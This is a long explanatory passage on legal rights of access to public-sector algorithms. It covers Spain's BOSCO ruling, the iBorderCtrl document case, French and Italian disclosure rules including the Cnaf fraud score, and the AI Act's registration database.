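Spain's transparency law lists interests that can justify a refusal, but any refusal must be proportionate and take account of a stronger public interest in access. The Tribunal Supremo found that the lower court had accepted the security argument without this weighing, and did the weighing itself.

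**Intellectual property.** The judges held that BOSCO was a computer program and that the state owned the copyright. They rejected Civio's argument that it was in effect a regulation written in computer language, and so had no copyright under Spanish law. But copyright exists mainly to reward creators and let them recover their investment, and the state had not written BOSCO to sell it. A law required the ministry to have such a program, and it served a public purpose. The risk of unauthorised reuse alone was therefore too weak a reason to withhold the code.

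The court added that the ministry could reduce this risk by attaching conditions, such as a ban on sharing the code or even a duty of confidentiality. Civio could then examine the code but not show it to anyone else. The court did not include any such conditions in its order.

**Public security.** The court could rule only on questions of law, so it had to accept the finding that disclosure creates risks, but it could decide the legal consequences of that finding. Spain's National Cryptologic Centre had said that revealing source code makes the weaknesses of *any* application more serious. The court reasoned that if this were enough to justify refusal, no authority would ever have to release any code, and Parliament had not written such an exception.

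They also pointed out that the code contained no applicants' data. Publishing code can improve security because outsiders find weaknesses and the authority has a reason to be careful from the start. Spain had published the code of its contact-tracing app, Radar COVID. The state had not described the specific dangers well enough, and any danger would be limited to a program that its own lawyers called auxiliary.

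This reasoning is persuasive against a general warning, but it would be less persuasive if a ministry could identify a particular risk, such as a database connection that an attacker could exploit. Even then, the ministry might be able to withhold details of the connection and release the eligibility rules.

The strongest consideration in Civio's favor was that BOSCO decides on a social right without giving reasons. An official who refuses a benefit should give the reasons in the letter. Because the basis for BOSCO's decisions is in its parameters, the court considered access to the code necessary to check whether the program follows the law. An error in the program also does more harm than one official's mistake, because the program repeats it in every similar case.

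The judges gave weight to Civio's role as a watchdog, drawing on the case law of the European Court of Human Rights. Spanish law, however, does not require applicants to have such a role or give a reason. The judges also noted that no independent authority was checking that programs like BOSCO worked properly. If a competent supervisor did examine such programs in future, a government could argue that the public had less need to see the code.

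Wisner Glusko, in *The Impact of the Bosco Case*, calls the judgment a turning point, and it is one for the principle of "algorithmic transparency", which the court derived from the constitutional right of access to public records. But the judges said only that authorities automating decisions must provide the information people need to understand how the system works, and that this *may* require access to the source code. The next applicant's request will therefore have to be weighed again.

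### After the judgment

The court ordered the ministry to hand over the code. According to Civio's *Management Report 2025*, the foundation was still waiting for it at the end of 2025 and planned to enforce the judgment in 2026. In August 2026, Civio's case page, *Towards transparency of automated decisions*, listed the functional analysis, the test cases and the judgment among the published files, but not the code. The ministry might have delivered the code under a duty of confidentiality, but there is no sign that it has.

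Such delays are common in Spain. For the period from 2015 to March 2025, Civio counted 324 transparency rulings that the central government had not complied with, and 942 that regional and local authorities had not complied with.

Even if the ministry delivers the code promptly, it is unclear which version Civio will get. Civio asked in 2018 for the code then in use. The rules have since added recipients of the minimum living income, a benefit Spain created in 2020, so BOSCO must have changed too. The current code would help today's applicants, but only the 2018 version could show why BOSCO refused someone that year, and the ministry may not have kept it.

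### A program that may not be AI

BOSCO applies rules that people wrote in advance. It compares a household's income with a limit and checks whether the household belongs to one of the listed groups. As far as the judgment describes it, the program does not learn from past applications or infer anything about them. BOSCO is therefore probably one of the fixed-rule programs that the AI Act's definition of an AI system excludes.

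If so, the ministry owes no technical documentation under Article 11 and no human oversight under Article 14, however many people depend on the system. A refused customer also cannot use Article 86 to ask for an explanation. If the ministry had trained a model on past decisions to do the same job, the system would very likely have been high-risk.

None of this affected Civio's request. Spain's transparency law covers documents and other content that an authority holds, in any format. The Supreme Court based its reasoning on automated decisions about rights, so it did not need to decide whether BOSCO was artificial intelligence.

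A publication duty limited to "AI" would exclude systems like BOSCO, for which publication works best. BOSCO is opaque because the ministry keeps it secret. If the code were published, anyone who can read code could trace how it reaches a result and run it on invented households to look for errors. People could learn much less from a trained model's source code, because the model's behaviour depends on what it learned from its data.

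If a law required publication only for AI, an authority could also avoid it by disputing that its system is AI. It could call the system a simple decision tree, as the Dutch state did with SyRI, and withhold the documents that would show whether that was true.

One argument for keeping the AI Act's definition narrow is that requiring a full conformity file for every spreadsheet that calculates a parking fee would waste a great deal of time. But a law on publication could have a different scope from a law on product safety, and cover programs that decide, or largely determine, a person's rights or benefits. French law already attaches duties to administrative algorithms, whether or not they are AI.

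### iBorderCtrl: a lie detector still in development

iBorderCtrl ran from September 2016 to August 2019, with about €4.5 million from the EU's Horizon 2020 research programme. A consortium of companies, universities and border authorities wanted to speed up checks on travellers entering the EU. Before leaving home, the traveller would sit in front of a webcam and answer an animated border guard's questions, for example about what was in their suitcase. Software would look for signs of lying in small movements of the face, and the officer at the border would receive a risk estimate.

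Such a system would be high-risk under the AI Act if border authorities used it, because Annex III lists polygraphs and similar tools. The Act would mostly not cover the research itself, because it generally exempts research and testing done before a system reaches the market, except for tests in real-world conditions.

On 5 November 2018 Breyer asked the Research Executive Agency, which managed the grant, for documents on the project's authorisation and for those that the consortium had produced along the way. He relied on Regulation 1049/2001, which gives EU citizens and residents a right of access to documents held by the EU institutions. The regulation works in steps:

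1. The applicant asks for documents and need not give a reason. The institution has 15 working days to reply, and can extend this by another 15 in exceptional cases.
2. After a refusal, the applicant can ask the institution to reconsider, with the same time limits.
3. If the institution still refuses, the applicant can go to the EU's General Court.

Under Article 4(2), the institution must refuse access if disclosure would undermine someone's commercial interests, including intellectual property, unless there is an "overriding public interest" in disclosure. If only part of a document is protected, the institution must release the rest.

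On 17 January 2019 the agency released parts of some documents and withheld the rest, mainly to protect the consortium's commercial interests. Breyer sued in March. He argued that the public needed to know whether a publicly funded lie detector was reliable, lawful and ethically acceptable before the technology was finished.

### What the EU courts decided

On 15 December 2021, in case T-158/19, the General Court annulled part of the agency's decision. The agency had failed to decide on the documents about the project's authorisation and had withheld too much of the other documents. A general discussion of the law and ethics of automated lie detection does not reveal how a company's product works, so the agency could not treat it as a commercial secret.

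Breyer lost on the parts that concerned the consortium's own methods and tools. The court accepted that competitors could profit from them. It recognised a public interest in debating whether such technology is desirable and deserves public money, but did not think this outweighed the commercial interest. Participants in Horizon 2020 projects must disseminate their results, and the court thought the public could base its debate on those. The court also gave weight to the fact that iBorderCtrl was a research project, not a system in use at the border.

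Breyer appealed on the question of the overriding public interest. The Court of Justice dismissed his appeal on 7 September 2023, in case C-135/22 P.

The courts were reasonably concerned that a company might avoid publicly funded research if its competitors could request its unfinished work. A prototype also does not refuse anyone entry to the EU. But published results are a poor substitute for the documents, because the consortium writes up the results itself, and a team that hopes to sell a lie detector has little reason to dwell on the detector's failures. In the Dutch benefits scandal, the scorecard revealed what the tax authority had left out of its descriptions of the model.

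The other difficulty is timing. If people can see the details only once a system is in use, they can't object to them until an authority has already spent the money and built its procedures around the system. This delay does little harm if a project never leads to a working system, but it matters if a border authority ends up buying one.

### Why one request got further

| | BOSCO | iBorderCtrl |
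|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Spanish transparency law of 2013 | Regulation 1049/2001 |
| Stage | In use, deciding on a social benefit | Research project |
| Owner of the technology | The state | Consortium of public and private bodies |
| Request | 17 September 2018 | 5 November 2018 |
| Final judgment | 11 September 2025 | 7 September 2023 |
| Time taken | Almost seven years | Four years and ten months |
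| Result in court | Access to the full source code | Access to authorisation files to be decided anew; more of the general legal and ethical analysis |
| What the requester could check | The program's design and test cases; the code only once the ministry delivers it | General legal and ethical questions, but not the workings of the lie detector |

The facts weighed in each case explain more of the difference than the two laws do. Both laws start from a right of access, allow exceptions and require some weighing against the public interest. But unlike iBorderCtrl, BOSCO was already refusing people, and the state could not claim to be protecting a business.

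Many high-risk systems combine features of both cases. The model Ines's agency uses affects her income every month, as BOSCO would, but the agency bought it from a company with competitors. Someone requesting the model's documentation could rely on the Supreme Court's argument about democratic control, but not on its argument about public ownership. Spanish law has a separate exception for economic and commercial interests, which the state did not invoke for BOSCO but which a software company would surely want the agency to invoke.

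### Seven years for a discount

Suppose a widow would pay €50 a month for electricity without the discount. If BOSCO wrongly refuses her, she loses €17.50 a month at the normal discount rate, which is €210 a year, or €1,470 over the seven years of Civio's lawsuit. She would not spend years in court over that sum, and no lawyer would advise her to, so only an organisation that cares about all the other refusals has a reason to sue.

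Civio won, but it still had to pay for its own side of three rounds of litigation to obtain code that the ministry could have sent in 2018. The Supreme Court cancelled the costs that the lower courts had imposed on Civio but ordered each side to bear its own, because the legal question had been open. The ministry had little to lose by refusing, since the code stayed secret during the litigation whether or not the ministry eventually won.

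The partial releases came much faster. The transparency council ordered disclosure of BOSCO's specification and test results five months after the request, and Breyer received the agency's partial answer in less than eleven weeks. For someone trying to find a misunderstood rule while it is still costing people money, a functional analysis after five months may be more useful than the complete code after seven years.

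## France and Italy: duties to disclose and explain administrative algorithms

Civio learned how BOSCO worked only because it asked and then sued. France requires public authorities to publish the rules of their main algorithms without being asked. Italy's highest administrative court, the Consiglio di Stato (Council of State), ruled against the education ministry in 2019 because teachers could not find out how a program had assigned their posts.

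### The French duties

French law treats algorithms as administrative documents, a principle that *France* (2026), an English-language account of the rules, traces to the Digital Republic Act of October 2016. The Act added several duties to the Code of relations between the public and the administration. These duties apply to algorithms in general, including both programs with fixed rules and trained models. They also cover decisions about companies and associations, according to data.gouv.fr's official guide, *Les algorithmes publics*.

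| Duty | When it applies | Who gets the information |
|---|---|---|
| Notice of the algorithm's use (Article L. 311-3-1) | An individual decision rests on an algorithm, even in part | The person concerned, automatically |
| Details of the processing (same article) | The person asks | The person concerned |
| Online publication of the main rules (L. 312-1-3) | Main algorithms behind individual decisions, at authorities with at least 50 staff | Everyone |
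| Release of source code as an administrative document (L. 300-2) | Someone asks | Anyone |

Journal officiel's *Décret n° 2017-330 du 14 mars 2017* (2017) governs the details that a person can request. The authority must explain in an intelligible form:

1. how much the algorithm contributed to the decision, and in what way;
2. which data it processed, and where they came from;
3. the parameters applied to the person's situation and, where applicable, their weights;
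4. the operations that the algorithm carried out.

The third item would help Ines most. Article 86 of the AI Act may give her only a general account of the model's role, whereas the French decree would entitle her to learn how much her change of address affected the decision. If the agency doesn't reply within a month, that legally counts as a refusal. She can then go to CADA, the commission on access to administrative documents, but its opinion does not bind the agency, so she may still have to go to court.

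All four duties have exceptions, including for public security, the security of information systems, and the detection and prevention of offences. An agency that uses a fraud score can invoke the last exception, arguing that claimants would learn to evade the score. A supplier's copyright or trade secrets can also prevent the release of source code.

Authorities that ignore these duties risk little. A fully automated decision is void without the notice. The government proposed this sanction in the Assemblée nationale's *Amendement n° 10* (2018), and it has applied since July 2020. The code sets no comparable penalty for failing to publish an algorithm's rules. It also does not require authorities to enter their algorithms in a central register, so it is hard to count how many comply. In *Transparence des algorithmes publics*, the member of parliament Paula Forteza asked the health minister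 how the family benefits agency was carrying out the notice duty.

### No sole reliance on an algorithm the authority cannot explain

In 2018 the French Parliament allowed authorities to take more individual decisions by algorithm alone. A group of senators challenged the law, arguing in part that a self-learning algorithm might apply rules that no authority had adopted. The Constitutional Council upheld the law in *Décision n° 2018-765 DC du 12 juin 2018*, but only because of its safeguards. The authority must tell people when it uses an algorithm and explain the algorithm on request. If the person affected appeals, the authority must reconsider the case without relying solely on the algorithm. It also may not automate decisions that use sensitive data, such as health or ethnic origin.

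The Council added the condition that the authority must master the algorithm and its changes well enough to explain to the person, in detail and in an intelligible form, how it applied the algorithm to her. An authority therefore cannot base a decision solely on an algorithm that can revise its own rules without the authority's control and validation.

This doesn't ban machine learning. Suppose Ines's agency trains its model every January, tests it and then leaves it unchanged for a year. The model passes the first part of the test because it cannot revise its own rules. But if it is a large neural network, the agency may be unable to explain how the model arrived at 87. In that case, the agency is not allowed to suspend her payment on the model's output alone. A short scoring sheet of the kind Cynthia Rudin recommends would pass both parts. A model that adjusts itself every night to the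 latest cases would fail the first part unless an official validated each adjustment.

The French rule binds the authority that makes the decision and requires it to give the person affected an explanation, whereas Article 14 of the AI Act does not rule out an opaque model as long as people can effectively oversee it. The French rule applies regardless of what the provider has documented, and whether or not the system counts as AI or appears in Annex III.

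The prohibition is weak because it covers only decisions based solely on an algorithm. If a caseworker clicks "suspend", the agency can say that a human decided, and the prohibition no longer applies, although the duties of notice and explanation remain. French courts could follow the SCHUFA judgment and treat the score itself as the decision. Claimants have made that argument against the French family benefits agency.

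### Parcoursup: an open platform and closed rankings

At a hearing published by the Assemblée nationale, a speaker distinguished algorithms that match supply with demand from those that predict from past cases. Parcoursup, the higher education admissions platform, uses the first kind.

Its predecessor, APB, made some admissions decisions automatically. According to the Conseil constitutionnel's *Commentaire Décision n° 2020-834 QPC du 3 avril 2020* (2020), APB ranked applicants for non-selective courses by school district, then by the order of their preferences, then by family situation. It broke ties with a random number and sent out offers automatically, without input from universities.

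Since 2018, universities and colleges have ranked their own applicants under Parcoursup. The platform combines these rankings with quotas, such as those for scholarship holders, and sends out the offers. The ministry published the code for this step in 2018, so programmers can check whether the quotas work as the law intends.

Institutions rank applicants themselves, and many first sort applications with their own formula, which critics call a "local algorithm", before a committee examines them. Suppose one applicant has 16 out of 20 in maths and 10 in French, and another has 12 and 18. With equal weights, the second leads by 15 to 13, but if maths counts three times as much as French, the first leads by 14.5 to 13.5. The national code does not include these formulas because it starts from the finished ranking.

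Parliament limited who could see these formulas to protect the secrecy of the committees' deliberations. An institution only has to tell applicants that they may ask for the criteria and the academic reasons behind its decision. The student union UNEF wanted the formulas themselves and challenged the restriction. In April 2020 the Constitutional Council accepted that deliberations could be secret, but not to the full extent Parliament had allowed. Once the admissions procedure is over, each institution must now publish the criteria it used and state to what extent it used algorithms.

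The compromise protects frank discussion in the committee, which is a reasonable aim. But a weighting fixed before anyone reads the applicants' files seems to have little to do with deliberation. A report issued after the procedure also helps next year's applicants more than someone who has just missed a place.

### The family benefits score

Local benefits offices pay 13.8 million households a month. The national family benefits agency, the Cnaf, uses a predictive model to identify which households have probably been overpaid by more than €600 within six months. The Cnaf's *Transparence et garanties éthiques autour de l'algorithme d'appui aux contrôles des CAF* (2026) describes the model as a logistic regression, which adds up the weights of a household's characteristics and converts the total into a probability. The Cnaf says it chose this method because people can read and explain it.

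For years outsiders could not read the algorithm's code. La Quadrature du Net, a French digital rights group, reports that the Cnaf first sent it a version with almost all the variable names blacked out, and eventually two usable versions. Both were older models, and the Cnaf refused to release the one in use. The director of a local office argued that the algorithm was neutral because "no one can explain why a file is targeted". It is wrong to say this of a logistic regression, because every weight is in the code and the office could have calculated what had raised any given score. As with the Dutch scorecards, the algorithm was opaque because it was kept secret.

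The older code had already contradicted the claim of neutrality. According to a parliamentary question published by the Assemblée nationale, its weights were between -0.81 and +0.89, so a single characteristic could more than halve or more than double a household's odds of a bad result. Low income, unemployment and receipt of the minimum income benefit all raised the score.

La Quadrature du Net and others have brought a case against the score before the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court. According to the group's brief, *Mémoire en observations* (2026), the Cnaf put the code of its new model online on 15 January 2026, then told the court five days later that the code of the current version had to stay secret. The agency had still not released the 2018 model, which was in use when the claimants began their challenge. The claimants asked for it again on 28 January, two days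 before filing the brief.

### What outsiders could read in the code

The new code has separate models for periods before and after France began to pre-fill income declarations in March 2025. La Quadrature du Net lists the "odds ratios" of the variables, meaning the factor by which each one multiplies the odds of a large overpayment while everything else stays the same. In the older-period model they include:

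- 2.7 for an average of over €250 a month in *prime d'activité*, a benefit for people on low wages;
- 1.9 for over €1,400 a month in benefits overall;
- 1.5 for a child over 19 in the household;
- 1.3 for a partner who is not working;
- 0.5 for an income of twice the minimum wage.

If the first four apply to a hypothetical couple who would otherwise have a 1% risk, multiplying the four ratios gives about 10, which raises their odds from 1:99 to about 10:99 and their risk to 9%. For a household with the same starting risk and an income of twice the minimum wage, the risk falls to about 0.5%.

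The code also contained details missing from the agency's explanatory note. The note listed a variable for children who are students, but only the code showed that it applied from the age of 16. A family needs even this small detail to check its score.

Some variables would surprise a claimant. In the October minutes of its ethics committee, Cnaf (2025) reports that a household's risk of being among the targets rises 2.9-fold if it has corrected its pre-filled income downwards at least twice, by €150 each time. Cnaf adds that such corrections are rare and usually mistaken. Still, a claimant whose employer really did report too much pay would raise her own score by making these corrections.

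This variable also best supports the case for secrecy, because a dishonest claimant who knew about it could avoid making a second correction. Claimants could do little to exploit most of the others. A family cannot change the age of a 20-year-old child, and a family that gave up part of its benefits to lower its score would only reduce what the agency pays it.

The code alone could not show whom the model selects. The Cnaf left out nationality, sex and address to limit discrimination, but its own statistics department found in October 2025 that households with a non-EU national were over-represented among the top 5% of scores, as were single parents, especially women. The claimants obtained this study because some of them sit on the agency's ethics committee. Someone with only the code would have found no nationality variable and might have concluded that the model was neutral towards foreigners.

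Over-representation does not prove unlawful discrimination. Single parents may have more overpayments because their benefits depend on circumstances that change often, and a model that looks for overpayments would then flag them more often. The Cnaf argues that its method targets low-income households by construction, and that random checks or a focus on the largest payments would burden other groups. It also disputes that its own study is reliable. The claimants reply that the study covered all recipients in 2024, so sampling error cannot explain the result.

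The French ombudsman, the Défenseur des droits, largely sides with the claimants. Its *La lutte contre la fraude aux prestations sociales* (2026) criticises the excessive targeting of certain groups, the loose justification for treating people differently, and the poor evaluation of effects on those targeted. It also criticises the letters people receive after a check for giving insufficient reasons.

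### Who decides to open a check

The Cnaf says that a human always decides whom to check, and that the score accounted for less than 1% of its 31.5 million checks in 2024. But most of those checks were automatic data comparisons. The score triggered about 160,000, or 6.5%, of the 2.5 million checks in which an inspector asked for documents or met the claimant.

Inspectors receive the files in order of score. According to minutes quoted by La Quadrature du Net, they check almost all files in the top 1% and far fewer of those further down the list. An inspector can skip a file, for example because a visit doesn't fit into the day's route, but that is hardly human judgement about the score.

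The agency's own advisers warned that a court could classify the process as an automated decision, even with a person involved, if it found the score decisive, according to the minutes of a November meeting (Cnaf, 2025). Before the Conseil d'État, the Cnaf argues that the score is not a decision because only an administrative act can be one. The claimants answer that "decision" in the GDPR is a term of EU law with its own, wider meaning. Their argument seems stronger after SCHUFA, although being checked is a less certain harm than being refused a loan.

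The word "decision" also limits the French disclosure duties. Notice, explanation and publication all require an *individual decision*, and an agency can say that selecting a file for a check is only a preparatory step. Ines's suspension would clearly be a decision, but if an inspector visits a French family because of its score, the family may get no notice unless the visit costs it money.

Fifteen organisations brought the case in October 2024, and by January 2026 there were 25 claimants, including two trade union federations and AlgorithmWatch. La Quadrature du Net's *CNAF's discriminatory scoring algorithm* (2026) reports that the claimants want a ban and want the Conseil d'État to refer the case to the CJEU. The written phase was due to close at the end of January 2026, and the claimants expected a public hearing that spring. They welcomed the publication of the code but said transparency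 alone was not enough.

### Italy: the teachers and the unknown algorithm

Italy's rules came from judges. In 2015 the country began recruiting teachers on a large scale, and the education ministry used an algorithm to assign them to schools automatically (Nicotra and Varone, 2019). Some teachers complained that it had sent them to distant provinces or to types of school they had not preferred, while lower-ranked colleagues got the posts they wanted.

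The Consiglio di Stato decided in their favour in *Sentenza n. 2270* (2019). It considered automation useful for large, routine procedures, but it regarded the algorithm as an administrative rule that people had made in mathematical form, subject to the ordinary principles of administrative law. *L'algoritmo nelle procedure valutative della P.A* (Desantis, 2019) describes the result as an "administrative act" in software form. Spain's Supreme Court later rejected a similar argument from Civio, which called BOSCO a regulation written in code.

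The court concluded from this that people must be able to find out who made the algorithm, how they developed it, what priorities it follows and which data it treats as relevant. The authority must also translate the formula into the legal rule behind it, so that citizens can understand the rule and judges can review it. The court found the procedure defective because nobody could tell how the algorithm had assigned the posts, and the teachers did not have to prove a specific error in the code.

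That last step matters in practice because it makes the Italian authority bear the consequences of its own opacity. The Madrid court, by contrast, had held Civio's lack of evidence against it, although the evidence was in code that Civio could not see.

A second case concerned transfers in 2016. The teachers had won in the lower court, and the ministry appealed. In Consiglio di Stato's *Sentenza n. 8472/2019* (2019), the court ruled for the teachers again and drew three principles from EU law, mainly the GDPR:

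- **Knowability.** Everyone has the right to know that an automated process concerns them and to receive meaningful information about its logic.
- **Non-exclusivity.** If an automated decision significantly affects someone, a human must be able to check it and then confirm or reject it.
- **Non-discrimination.** The authority must use suitable statistical methods, correct inaccurate data and prevent discriminatory effects. An algorithm can be knowable and subject to human review and still breach this principle.

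The court also addressed the secrecy of companies that supply such software, reasoning that they accept the transparency that comes with public power when they place their tools at its service. The argument is attractive because companies choose whether to sell to the state, whereas a teacher has no say in which algorithm assigns her post. But it may go too far as a rule for every case. The CJEU later held in Dun & Bradstreet that national law may not settle the balance between access and trade secrets in advance, and a supplier could try to use that reasoning against automatic disclosure.

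The teachers' program followed fixed criteria, so the ministry could have explained it. It is less clear whether a trained model can ever be "knowable" in this sense. Under the 2270 ruling, people should settle all the choices when they design the algorithm and leave none to the software. A neural network that finds its own patterns in old files does not easily meet that requirement.

### What the Italian legislature added

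Parliament has since written parts of this case law into statute. The 2023 code on public contracts repeats the three principles for automated decisions in procurement. It also requires authorities to secure the source code and documentation when they buy such systems, and to list the systems they use on their websites. An authority that follows these rules would have the documentation it is supposed to explain, while an agency that relies on Article 11 of the AI Act might not.

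Italy's general AI law, Law 132 of September 2025, is much less specific. Its own Article 14 requires public authorities that use AI to ensure that the people concerned can know how it works and trace its use. AI may only support decisions, and the official remains solely responsible for them. The article does not require authorities to publish any particular document, and it does not specify how much the official must understand about the AI.

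The clause on responsibility could even make matters worse for someone in the caseworker's position, because it places the blame on the official who signs. Ben Green fears that oversight rules in general have this effect. Letting officials refuse to sign when nobody can explain the output to them would help more. The requirement to respect a person's "decision-making power" gives them an argument for refusing, but a weak one when their manager has a backlog to clear.

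### Publication before the decision or annulment after it

The French approach can reveal a problem before anyone sues. Researchers, journalists and welfare advisers can read the Cnaf's code today without having lost a benefit themselves. But the Cnaf published it more than nine years after the Digital Republic Act, under pressure from litigation, and the law has no real penalty for such a delay.

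If an Italian ministry keeps its algorithm secret, a court can annul the decisions based on it, which is a much better incentive to disclose. But someone has to sue, and the court reviews only the procedure challenged in that case. The ruling on the 2016 transfers came in December 2019, in the fourth school year after the ministry's order.

Under the French rules, Ines could have asked for her parameters in March and, if the agency answered on time, found the mistaken one in April, while she still had her flat. The agency might have refused on fraud prevention grounds. An Italian court could have annulled the suspension because nobody could explain the score, but by then someone else would probably have been living in her flat.

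## The EU database and supervisors' confidential access

The French publication rules bind only French authorities. The AI Act's own publication duty applies across the EU but covers much less than the technical documentation. Providers of most high-risk systems, and the public authorities that use them, must enter certain facts in a database that anyone can search. Supervisors can demand the rest of the documentation but must keep it confidential.

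### What a provider must register

Article 49 requires the provider to register a system before selling it or putting it into service. The EU database covers systems that are high-risk under Annex III, so AI that is high-risk only as part of a regulated product is not included. Systems for critical infrastructure, such as electricity supply, go into national registers instead, and Article 49 does not require member states to open those registers to the public.

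The table below combines the database fields listed in the European Commission's *Annex VIII* with the restrictions in the Commission's *Article 49*. Both texts reproduce the law as amended in July 2026.

| Field in Annex VIII | Most Annex III systems | Police, migration, asylum and border systems |
|---|---|---|
| Provider, trade name, intended purpose (A1–5) | Public | Supervisors only |
| Data used and operating logic (A6) | Public | Not in the database |
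| Status and countries (A7, A10) | Public | Supervisors only |
| Certificate from a notified body, if any (A8–9) | Public | Not in the database |
| EU declaration of conformity (A11) | Public | Not in the database |
| Instructions for use (A12) | Public | Not in the database |
| Link to further information, optional (A13) | Public | Not in the database |
| Public deployer and the system it uses (C1–3) | Public | Supervisors only |
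| Summaries of the deployer's impact assessments (C4–5) | Public | Not in the database |

The operating logic of the model that scored Ines is therefore public, but the provider only has to give a "basic and concise description" of it. An entry might read: "The system uses household, income and payment data. A statistical model compares each household with past cases and gives a score from 0 to 100." This would probably satisfy the annex, but it wouldn't tell Ines why she scored 87.

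The same field covers the system's inputs, which could be more revealing. An honest list of inputs would have contradicted the Dutch tax authority's denial that it selected benefit applicants by nationality. But the authority could have written "personal details" instead, and the annex doesn't clearly forbid such a vague entry.

The instructions for use are the most useful attachment. A welfare adviser could learn from them that the provider expects every file to be checked individually, and then ask the agency how a caseworker checks forty in a morning. She would need to read the accuracy figures carefully, because a large share of flags can be wrong even when overall accuracy is high, as in the invented city.

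The declaration of conformity is the provider's own signed statement that the system complies with the Act. For a benefits model, no outside body has checked that statement beforehand. The public gets the provider's conclusion but not the test reports it is based on.

The European Commission's *Article 71* requires the public part of the database to be user-friendly, easy to navigate and machine-readable. A journalist should therefore be able to download every entry on benefits and compare them, which would be better than asking each agency separately.

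### What a public authority adds

Public authorities, EU institutions and those acting on their behalf must also register their use of a high-risk system. They provide their name, a link to the provider's entry, a summary of the data protection impact assessment if the law requires one, and a summary of the findings of the fundamental rights impact assessment under Article 27.

Article 27 applies to public bodies, to private companies that provide public services, and to deployers of systems for credit scoring or for life and health insurance. Before first using the system, they must describe:

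- the process in which they will use it, and for how long and how often;
- the groups of people it is likely to affect, and the specific risks of harm to them;
- how they will implement human oversight;
- what they will do if the risks materialise, including how people can complain.

The deployer sends the results to the market surveillance authority. The public sees only the summary, for which Annex VIII sets no minimum content. Ines's agency could report that it "found a low residual risk and assigned trained staff to oversee the system". It would not have to say how many staff it assigned, how long they have for each file, or how often they depart from the score.

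The July 2026 amendment may make these summaries less informative. The European Union now lets deployers refer to sections of their data protection assessment instead of repeating them. This saves work and loses nothing if done well, but the public may then read a summary of an assessment whose main analysis is in another document, also available only as a summary.

Banks and insurers must carry out the Article 27 assessment but do not have to register their use of a system. A consumer could look up a credit agency's scoring model but not find out which banks use it or what risks they identified. A recital reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents* allows deployers that are not required to register to do so voluntarily, but a bank has little reason to.

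### Systems the public cannot look up

AI systems for law enforcement, migration, asylum and border control, including biometric systems used for those purposes, go into a secure, non-public section of the EU database. Only the European Commission and the national authorities that supervise these systems, normally data protection authorities, can open their respective parts of that section. AI systems for courts, benefits, credit and jobs stay in the public section.

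The entries hidden from the public are also incomplete. The provider does not enter the operating logic or the instructions for use, and the police force or border agency does not enter either summary. *Annex II*, published by the civil liberties group Statewatch, reproduces the original fields and marks the ones that do not apply to these systems. A supervisor who wants to know how such a system works has to ask for its documentation.

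If border guards used a lie detector like the one tested in iBorderCtrl, a traveller could not find it in the database. The usual reason for secrecy is that criminals could exploit details of how police systems work. That is a decent reason to withhold instructions and indicators, but a weaker reason to conceal that an asylum agency uses a certain kind of software to assess applications.

### The dispute over self-exempted systems

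A provider that exempts its own system from the high-risk category under Article 6(3) must still register it under Article 49(2). In November 2025, the European Commission proposed to delete this duty as part of the Digital Omnibus on AI.

The Commission wanted to reduce the burden on companies whose systems perform harmless tasks in sensitive areas. Its staff estimated that registration takes no more than two and a half hours on average and costs a company €100. Industry largely welcomed the proposal, while civil society and some legislators feared an enforcement loophole, according to *A view from Brussels* by the IAPP, a professional association for privacy specialists.

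More than 50 organisations, including consumer groups, trade unions and Norway's equality ombud, signed Access Now's *A call to EU legislators*. They objected that providers could exempt themselves without anyone noticing. Supervisors would not know how many had done so, or whether one country had 3,000 exemptions and another six. Careful companies could lose business to competitors who declared their own systems harmless, and the people affected could not challenge an exemption they had never heard of. The signatories considered a €100 saving severely disproportionate to these risks.

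Their argument is convincing. The Commission assumes that exempted systems are harmless, but only the provider has made that judgement, and registration helps others check it. The duty is also hard to present as a serious burden, given the Commission's own cost estimate.

The legislators kept the duty, which law firm Travers Smith's *EU agrees to delay key AI Act compliance deadlines* describes as a reversal of earlier drafts. In the amendment's recitals, the European Union calls registration "crucial for effective market surveillance and public accountability", but it also wanted a simpler and more proportionate procedure. It therefore deleted two of the nine points in Section B of Annex VIII. Point 7 had required a short summary of why the provider considered the system not to be high-risk, and point 9 a list of the member states where it was available.

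Suppose a company claims the exemption for preparatory work for a tool it sells to summarise benefit applications. Under the old rules, its database entry might have explained that the tool only extracts dates and amounts, and that a caseworker reads the original documents before deciding. An adviser who knew that their clients' caseworkers never open the originals could have reported the discrepancy. Now the entry names the exemption but gives no reasons.

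Deleting point 7 can't have saved companies much work, since they still have to document their assessment before selling the system. National authorities can request that document, but the public cannot.

The loss of point 9 weakens the comparison the civil society groups wanted to make. The entry still gives the provider's address, but a company in Dublin may sell its tool in Spain and Poland. Public authorities also don't have to register their use of exempted systems, so a Polish claimant can see that the tool exists but not whether anyone in Poland uses it.

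The amendment also left Article 49(4) requiring providers of exempted police and border systems to submit the information in point 9, which no longer exists. The article does not require them to submit point 6, which identifies the exemption they rely on, so supervisors cannot see even that in the database.

### When registration becomes compulsory

The July amendment did not postpone Section 5 of Chapter III, which contains Article 49. Digital Policy Alert's *AI Act including business registration requirement for Annex III high-risk AI systems* records that the registration duty "formally remains applicable" from 2 August 2026, the Act's general starting date.

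Several other provisions make this reading hard to apply. Article 6 on classification, Article 13 on instructions for use and Article 27 on the fundamental rights assessment are all postponed. A provider that registered now would have to attach instructions that the Act does not yet require and a declaration that its system meets requirements that do not yet apply.

The Act's list of fines mostly covers registration indirectly, through Article 16 for providers and Article 26 for deployers, and both articles are postponed. Member states can set penalties for other infringements, but a national authority would struggle to justify fining a company for not registering a system that the law does not yet classify as high-risk.

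The same question arises for Article 86, on explanations, but the case for a later start is stronger for registration because it depends on many postponed documents. The legislators could have settled the question by adding Article 49 to the list of postponed provisions.

The grace period for older systems covers registration too, so a bank's unchanged scoring model from 2026 may never appear in the database.

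### A database of test entries

Companies could not comply yet because the real database does not exist. The Commission expects to set it up only in the second half of 2027, according to Henning (2026), *EU's high-risk AI database pushed back to mid-to-late 2027*, a report for the news site Euractiv.

The European Commission already has a trial website. Its *Welcome to the High-Risk AI Systems Database* page calls the site the official database but carries the label "POC", for proof of concept. In August 2026, the site's *High-risk AI systems* page listed 23 systems, including one from a provider called "High Risk Test CY" that runs on "TESTING DATA". The *Deployments* page had 22 entries, including one that lists a Stockholm border agency as the user of a system for monitoring agriculture.

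These entries suggest how little a provider might write, although they aren't evidence of what European authorities use. The entry for a hiring system called AI_BIAS describes the information the system uses as "data of candidates". If the Commission accepts entries like that from real companies, the field on data and operating logic will be almost worthless.

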